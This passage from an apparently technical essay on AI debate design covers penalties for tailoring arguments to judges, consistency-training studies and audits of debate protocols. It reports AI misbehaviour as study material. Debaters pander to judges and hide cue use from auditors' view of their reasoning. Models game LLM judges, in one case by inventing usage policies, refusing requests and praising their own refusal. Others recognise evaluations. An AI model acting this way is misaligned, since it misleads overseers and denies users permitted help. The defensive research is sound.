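In the park example, the designer only has to record which of three appeals the debater makes. Real arguments are free text, and two samples almost never match word for word, even for the same judge, so the designer has to choose a feature to compare. This choice determines which grades of tailoring the penalty applies to.

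| Feature | How to compare it | Tailoring it catches | How a debater could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Shared words, or the probability of the same text under each cue | Vocabulary, background and any larger change that needs new words | Keep most of the speech identical and change the one sentence that matters |
| Claims made | List the factual claims and the policy defended | Changed facts and positions | State every claim to every judge but develop only the one that suits her |
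| Moral values invoked | Classify the reasons as care, order, cost and so on | Changed moral framing | Suggest a value through an anecdote without naming it |
| Evidence omitted | Check each speech against a fixed list of relevant facts | Selective omission | Mention the awkward fact in half a clause, or leave it out for everyone |

Word counts are a poor guide to framing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. Mentioning the reception last leaves a better impression than mentioning the controversy last, although the words are nearly the same. The paper lists 38 such techniques in seven categories, including selective facts, missing context and different standards of proof. A judge model scores pairs of answers against this list, which is closer to what a debate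 designer needs than a word count.

Their work also shows how a model can satisfy a consistency measure without improving. They asked models for the same kind of text about matched subjects from the left and the right, such as gun control and gun rights. A model that hedged on everything could score well on even treatment while being little help, so they rewarded balance only when the answer was also substantive. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 20.9% to 61.5% on even framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% on even helpfulness, as scored by a judge model not used in training.

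Hedging loses debates, so a debater has more reason to look for framings that change votes without changing the classifier's labels. If the judge's comments mention her daughter, a debater might describe children walking past the tents. A classifier could label this as an appeal to care, even though it works on this judge as an appeal to order. The designer should have people read the most successful arguments and update the labels during training.

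### Invariance is not neutrality

A debater that makes the care appeal to every judge incurs no penalty, since its choice reveals nothing about the judge. In the pool with 60% type A judges, the common appeal still wins slightly more often, so training gives the debater a small incentive to avoid the care appeal. When 80% of judges are type A, the care appeal wins more often, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't alter that.

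The penalty can then make things worse for the minority. In the 80% pool, a debater that knows each judge's type and pays no penalty wins 70% of the time with both types. With a penalty weight of 0.2 per bit or more, its best policy is to make the care appeal to everyone, which wins 70% of the time with type A but only 30% with type B. The debater now tailors its argument to the majority instead of to each judge. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) describes the same tendency in a two-option example, where a decision-maker who grows more confident in one state eventually ignores the other option, and does so sooner when information costs are higher.

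Like a swap test, the penalty does not catch a debater trained to suit a single frozen judge. Invariance only means that the debater gives every judge the same argument. Whether that argument is fair to them all depends on the mix of judges, so the penalty should be combined with a balanced pool of judges or worst-type training.

### Evidence from consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions without a cue, then added a user's suggested answer to each question and trained the model to give its original response anyway. The model's tendency to follow suggested answers fell by 86% on new tasks, compared with 28% for a control model trained on its own answers without cues.

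The effect was smaller on cues the model had not trained on. Across eight such kinds of cue, biased reasoning fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. It fell by only 11% when the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer, which is perhaps the cue most like a debate. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5% after training. The control's accuracy was 61.1%, so the small loss probably came from the extra training rather than from consistency.

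In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the method on newer models, along with a version that matches the model's internal activations instead of its output. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without suggestions.

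| Model | Training | Avoided the suggested answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Match output | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Match activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match output | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash started out less sycophantic, improved less and lost some accuracy. Irpan and colleagues warn that these methods assume the model behaves well without the cue, and that if it doesn't, training could make it consistently unsafe.

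Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to be sycophantic and then applied consistency training. Matching activations raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points on average. Matching output raised it by 10 points, but sycophancy did not rise in enough of the runs to rule out chance. Even the models' answers without a cue were often sycophantic, so the training copied the sycophancy. A debater that has already learned to please one judge could likewise come to do so more uniformly. A designer should therefore apply the penalty from the start of training, or correct the default argument first.

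*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on the same data, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four made the models less likely to follow the cue used in training, and accuracy without cues fell by at most five points on the main test. Effects on other kinds of cue were again weaker.

Cues that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues that named a wrong one. The training taught the models to give cues less weight but not to judge when a cue was right. A debater might similarly learn to ignore a judge who says she did not understand something.

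All the training cues came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, the two methods that match a model's internal computations removed less than a tenth of the remaining influence of wrong cues. Judges in a debate give cues about themselves in comments between speeches, so a designer should swap cues in every round, not only in the opening description.

A trained Gemma model seemed to resist cues suggesting other answers partly because it preferred D, which it chose for 54% of questions without cues. After correcting for this preference, Gupta and colleagues found that it resisted cues placed after the answer options no better than the model trained to match output did.

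None of these studies trained models to debate, and Gupta and colleagues mention no such work in their review of consistency methods. The tests mostly used multiple-choice questions with known answers, where the right response to a user's opinion is usually to ignore it. They also measured one response at a time, without an opponent or a reward for winning votes. Consistency training could be easier to undo in a debater, because each round of training that rewards winning verdicts would encourage it to tailor its arguments again.

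### The cost to useful explanation

The main objection to the penalty is that it discourages debaters from adapting their explanations to what the judge knows. A judge who has never seen police clear a camp needs an explanation that a former police officer does not. If the penalty covers the whole speech, the debater has to either bore the former officer or confuse the other judge. Models trained for consistency follow correct cues less, which suggests that the penalty would suppress some useful adaptation.

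The penalty can cover a single behavior instead of the whole speech. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) penalized differences in only one chosen behavior. They sampled 128 responses to each prompt, counted how often the model gave the answer that a cue in the prompt pointed to, and rewarded responses that brought this rate closer to the rate without the cue. On cues held out from training, this reduced cue-following as much as matching whole responses did in one of the two models, and more in the other.

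As a side effect, matching whole responses made the models mention the cue less often when it had still changed their answer. Rate matching mostly avoided this, although one of the two models did mention the training cue less. An auditor who reads a debater's private reasoning is worse off if the debater stops writing "this judge cares about order" but keeps acting on it.

The method does not need a prompt without a cue, which suits debates because every judge has some outlook. A designer can pull the rates at which the debater makes an appeal to each judge type toward their average. If the debater makes the care appeal to 89% of type A judges and 33% of type B judges, training would move both rates toward 61%. As with the information penalty, the penalty is zero when the rates are equal, so a debater that argues from care every time is not penalized.

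Penalizing a single feature protects explanation only if the two can be separated. For example, a debater explaining how police clear a camp has to mention policing, and a classifier that looks for topics would count that as an appeal to order. The labels should record the reasons the debater gives for its side and leave out direct answers to the judge's questions. Imran and colleagues similarly warn that their reward can still restrain behavior that nearly always accompanies the penalized behavior.

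The reply also doesn't cover cases where changing the penalized feature is useful. A judge may say that she has heard enough about safety and wants to know about policing. A debater that is heavily penalized for changing which moral values it appeals to would have a reason to give her the usual mix anyway. The designer has to accept some of this loss, or lower the penalty's weight and accept more pandering.

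A sensible starting point is to let debaters change wording, background and order for each judge without penalty, and to put a moderate penalty on changing the values they invoke and the evidence they leave out. If a debater contradicts itself on facts or positions between judges, the designer should count that as a loss, because a debater that can win 30 more points by giving two judges different counts of shelter beds would accept a small penalty and keep doing it.

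## Auditing a finished protocol

After hiding the judge, balancing the pool and setting a penalty, a designer still has to check whether these measures worked. An audit can do this with four tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. First, a separate model tries to predict the judge's type. Second, a swap test changes only the cues about the judge. Third, new types of judge read the debates. Fourth, the auditor trains a debater to exploit judge profiles. The auditor should run the tests on the protocol exactly as people will use it, and decide in advance what result would count as a failure.

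### Predicting the judge's type

The auditor repeats the earlier test of what a debater can infer, but here a separate model guesses judges' private questionnaire answers from everything the debaters could see. The auditor then compares the guesses with the real answers. The model should first be trained on some judges whose answers it can see, because a debater can learn similar patterns from verdicts. It should be tested on different judges, since it could recognize the style of a judge from its training data.

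The number of judges limits this test more than the number of debates. With the win rates in the park example, the gain from tailoring stays below one point only if guesses are right less than about 58% of the time. With 30 judges, the measured accuracy can be off by 18 points. With 600, the margin is about four points. A city with a small panel can recruit more people from the same source and have them comment on the debates under the same rules.

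The auditor should also plant an obvious cue in a few transcripts, such as a comment that cities should house people before policing them. If the model misses that cue, its failure to guess the other judges' types is only weak evidence that their transcripts don't reveal them.

If the model does no better than the base rate, the debater probably has little information about the judge's type, though a more capable debater might still find cues that the model missed. If the model does well, the debater could learn the judge's type but may not use it. A search found no published debate experiment that reports this test.

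### Swapping the judge's cues

In the swap test, the auditor keeps the question, the debater's side and the opponent's speeches the same, and writes two versions of the judge's comments. In one, the judge of the park debate says people need somewhere safe to sleep, and in the other she says, at equal length, that paths need to stay clear. The debater writes several speeches for each version.

Raters then compare pairs of speeches without knowing which comments the debater saw. They mark the most serious difference they find, on a scale that runs from vocabulary and background, through emphasis, moral framing and omitted evidence, to the position defended and the facts asserted. The auditor first removes any quotations from the judge so that raters cannot guess which comments the debater saw. Two raters should grade each pair independently. Some pairs should come from the same version of the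 comments, to show how much speeches differ by chance.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a simple formula to separate an AI judge's reaction to a changed input from random variation between runs. The same reasoning works for debaters if raters give each speech one of two labels, such as care-led or order-led. Let r be the share of pairs with different labels when the cue is the same, and D the share when the cue changes. If the debater responds to the cue in a share s of debates, then

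D = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r

The labels differ if the debater responds and chance doesn't cancel the response, or if it doesn't respond and chance alone changes the label. Solving for s gives

s = (D − r) / (1 − 2r)

For example, suppose labels differ in 20% of pairs with the same cue and 44% of pairs with different cues. Then s = (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.6 = 0.4, so the debater responds to the cue in 40% of debates. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give only 24%.

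A swap test can find no difference for several reasons. The cue may never have reached the debater, or may have been too weak to reveal the judge's type. The auditor can check this by having the prediction model predict the type from the two versions. The raters may also have missed a subtle change, so the auditor should include a few pairs that a person wrote to differ in framing. If both checks succeed, the debater either did not respond to the cue or panders to every judge in the same way, and the swap test cannot distinguish these two cases.

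The debater may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. It also cites a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. The auditor can make recognition less likely by using comments from real judges and mixing the swapped debates with ordinary ones.

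### Trying judge types left out of training

To catch a debater that panders to everyone alike, the designer sets aside at least one type of judge before training. New judges of familiar types are not enough, because appeals that win over the training judges will probably work on them too. In the park example, the designer might train on care-first and order-first judges and hold out judges who care mainly about cost.

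After training, both groups read the same transcripts. Each pair of debaters should speak in both orders. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, when the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in all but one pairing of models.

The types of judge left out of training may be harder to persuade, so both groups should also read debates by the untrained debater. If training raises the win rate from 50% to 62% with the training judges and from 44% to 50% with the others, the gains are 12 and six points, so half of the improvement with the training judges does not carry over to the others.

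If the two rises match, the debater has learned something that also persuades people outside its training pool. It could have learned to argue better or to exploit a weakness that both groups share. Even judges from different model families can share a weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts on grade-school math answers. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while about 20% of them were correct. A panel that accepted an answer only when three model families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

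Training can also teach a model a trick that impresses a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, some models learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and praise their own refusal. The larger model serving as the outside judge gave these answers high scores. GPT-4.1 also scored them highly on a separate benchmark, where a small model using this trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the outputs, so an auditor should have people read a sample of winning speeches even when the win rates look good.

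One unseen LLM judge is too few for an audit, because judges of similar size can differ widely. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested three judges from different families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training raised the rate at which they accepted wrong answers, closing 37% to 85% of the gap between the starting rate and 100%, depending on the judge. An attempt to predict from early measurements how badly new judges would do was inconclusive.

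In mathematics, Zhou found that the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute. This remedy does not carry over to the park question, because a judge who commits to an answer there before hearing the debate has mostly stated her own outlook.

### Training a debater to exploit profiles

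The first three tests examine the debater as it is. To estimate how much a better debater could gain, the auditor copies it and trains the copy to win using each judge's questionnaire answers. The opponent stays fixed and never sees the answers. To control for the extra practice, a second copy gets the same training but with the answers of a different, randomly chosen judge. The difference between the two copies' win rates estimates how much knowing the judge helps. A third copy, which sees only the cues that the protocol lets through, shows how much of that advantage remains after the designer has hidden the judge.

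*Can we trust the judge*, a forum post about testing debate, describes a 2025 proposal by Buhl and colleagues to train one debater adversarially while keeping the other fixed, so that the trained debater exposes flaws a human judge might miss. In the audit, the trained debater looks for flaws in the protocol.

The trained copy will find only the weaknesses it happens to try. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured how exposed a judge was to various patterns of answer before training, then tracked which patterns models exploited. Whether a model exploited a pattern depended on how readily it already produced that pattern, as well as on how often the judge wrongly accepted it. One model produced the relevant kind of answer only five times in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. The auditor should therefore first train the copy on some well-tailored speeches, written by people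 or another model, so that it starts out producing similar ones. Measuring the judge's exposure in advance could also show which appeals to include.

A substitute that takes fewer resources is to generate 20 speeches for each judge, with and without the profile, and keep the one that a model of that judge scores highest. An Arcadia Alignment experiment that selected answers this way produced small accuracy gains, but it covered too few questions for them to be statistically significant, so an audit would need far more.

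A small gain is reassuring only if the training was long and began with tailored speeches, and even then it is a lower bound on what a more capable debater could gain. A large gain shows that the protocol depends on keeping profiles away from debaters, but not that the debater due for release exploits them. The gain also looks larger because the opponent is fixed and cannot learn to answer the new appeals. The auditor should keep the copies trained to exploit profiles, and their transcripts, out of later training.

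### How many debates the audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to tell a 60% win rate with profiles from 55% without them. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of debates needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55, this is

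n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

Both conditions together need 3,060 human verdicts, which would cost about $13,800 at the $4.50 per debate that Liu and colleagues paid. Comparing the rises in win rate for two groups of judges, as in the test on types left out of training, takes about 3,060 debates in each of four groups. Telling 51% from 50%, a gap that training can still exploit, takes about 39,000 debates in each condition.

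The formula assumes that verdicts are independent. Ten debates on the same question give less information than ten debates on different questions, because some questions favor one side whoever argues it. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, running ten debates per question raises the number of verdicts required from 1,530 to about 4,300. Asking the same LLM judge repeatedly adds even less information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model judging alone was right 46.3% of the time, and a jury of five copies was right 48.2% of the time.

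When the judge is a model, pairing can reduce the number of debates needed. If the model judges each debate once with the tailored speech and once with the general one, and its verdict differs in 20% of pairs, about 625 pairs are enough. This doesn't work with human judges, because a person who has already read a debate cannot judge it afresh.

The table shows the smallest gap that existing experiments could detect with 80% power. Except for the last row, the figures assume independent verdicts and win rates or accuracies near 55–60%.

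| Experiment | Size of each condition | Smallest gap it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of side with and without a description of the judge (Carro and colleagues, 2025) | 145 questions per model | 16 points |
| Debate against consultancy on COVID-19 claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 448 sessions | 9 points |
| The same comparison among skeptical judges | About 220 sessions | 13 points |
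| Formats compared with human judges (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | About 100 people | 20 points |
| Rhetorical tricks in detective-story debates (Liu and colleagues) | 369 people in total | 8 points, from the published interval |

None of these experiments could reliably detect a five-point effect. Some findings are still sound because the effects were much larger, as with models that switched sides to suit a judge. The null results are much weaker evidence. Among skeptical judges, debate's advantage of 4.7 points was not significant, and confirming a gap of that size would take about 1,580 sessions per format. Confirming the 1.2-point difference between debaters that knew the judge's persona and those that did not would take nearly 19,000 debates per condition. Carro and colleagues planned the sample for their 2026 study to detect a medium-sized effect, which was reasonable for comparing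 formats, but a sample of that size would be too small for an audit.

Even if both conditions have 1,530 debates and identical win rates, the 95% interval for the difference in win rates extends 3.5 points on either side of zero. The auditor should therefore set the largest gain in win rate the designer will tolerate and pass the protocol only if the whole interval lies below it.

### Matching failures to countermeasures

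When a test fails, the fix usually has a drawback. For example, the word limit that Kenton and colleagues set for their critic also kept it from explaining its points in full. In the table, "debate experiment" means that researchers tried the measure in debates, and "nearby setting" means that they tested the measure or the failure in other tasks.

| Failure | Countermeasure | Side effect | Evidence |
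|---|---|---|---|
| Names, metadata or past verdicts reveal the judge | Remove them and relabel the judge for every debate | Debaters cannot prepare background for a particular judge | Nearby setting |
| The judge's questions reveal her outlook | Fix the questions in advance or release hers late | Misunderstandings last longer | Argument only for concealment; debate experiments measured accuracy |
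| The debater fits one frozen judge | Rotate judges at random | Costs more, and leaves shared preferences in place | Nearby setting for the failure; argument only for the remedy |
| The debater fits the majority of the pool | Balance the types or weight the worst-served type | Gives small or hostile groups more influence | Argument only |
| The debater recognizes types and changes its reasons | Penalize arguments that change with the judge | Can suppress useful explanation or entrench a slanted default | Nearby setting |
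| The debater tells judges different facts or defends different positions | Require one statement of the policy and count contradictions as losses | Leaves less room to refine a position | Argument only |
| Both debaters omit a fact the judge would dislike | Require answers to a fixed list of factual questions | Uses up words, and someone has to choose the list | Argument only |
| Judges share a blind spot | Use a jury whose members make different errors | Costs more, and amplifies any error they still share | Debate experiment, too small to show a benefit over one judge |
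| The debater wins by length | Limit words and penalize excess | Leaves less room for nuance | Debate experiment |
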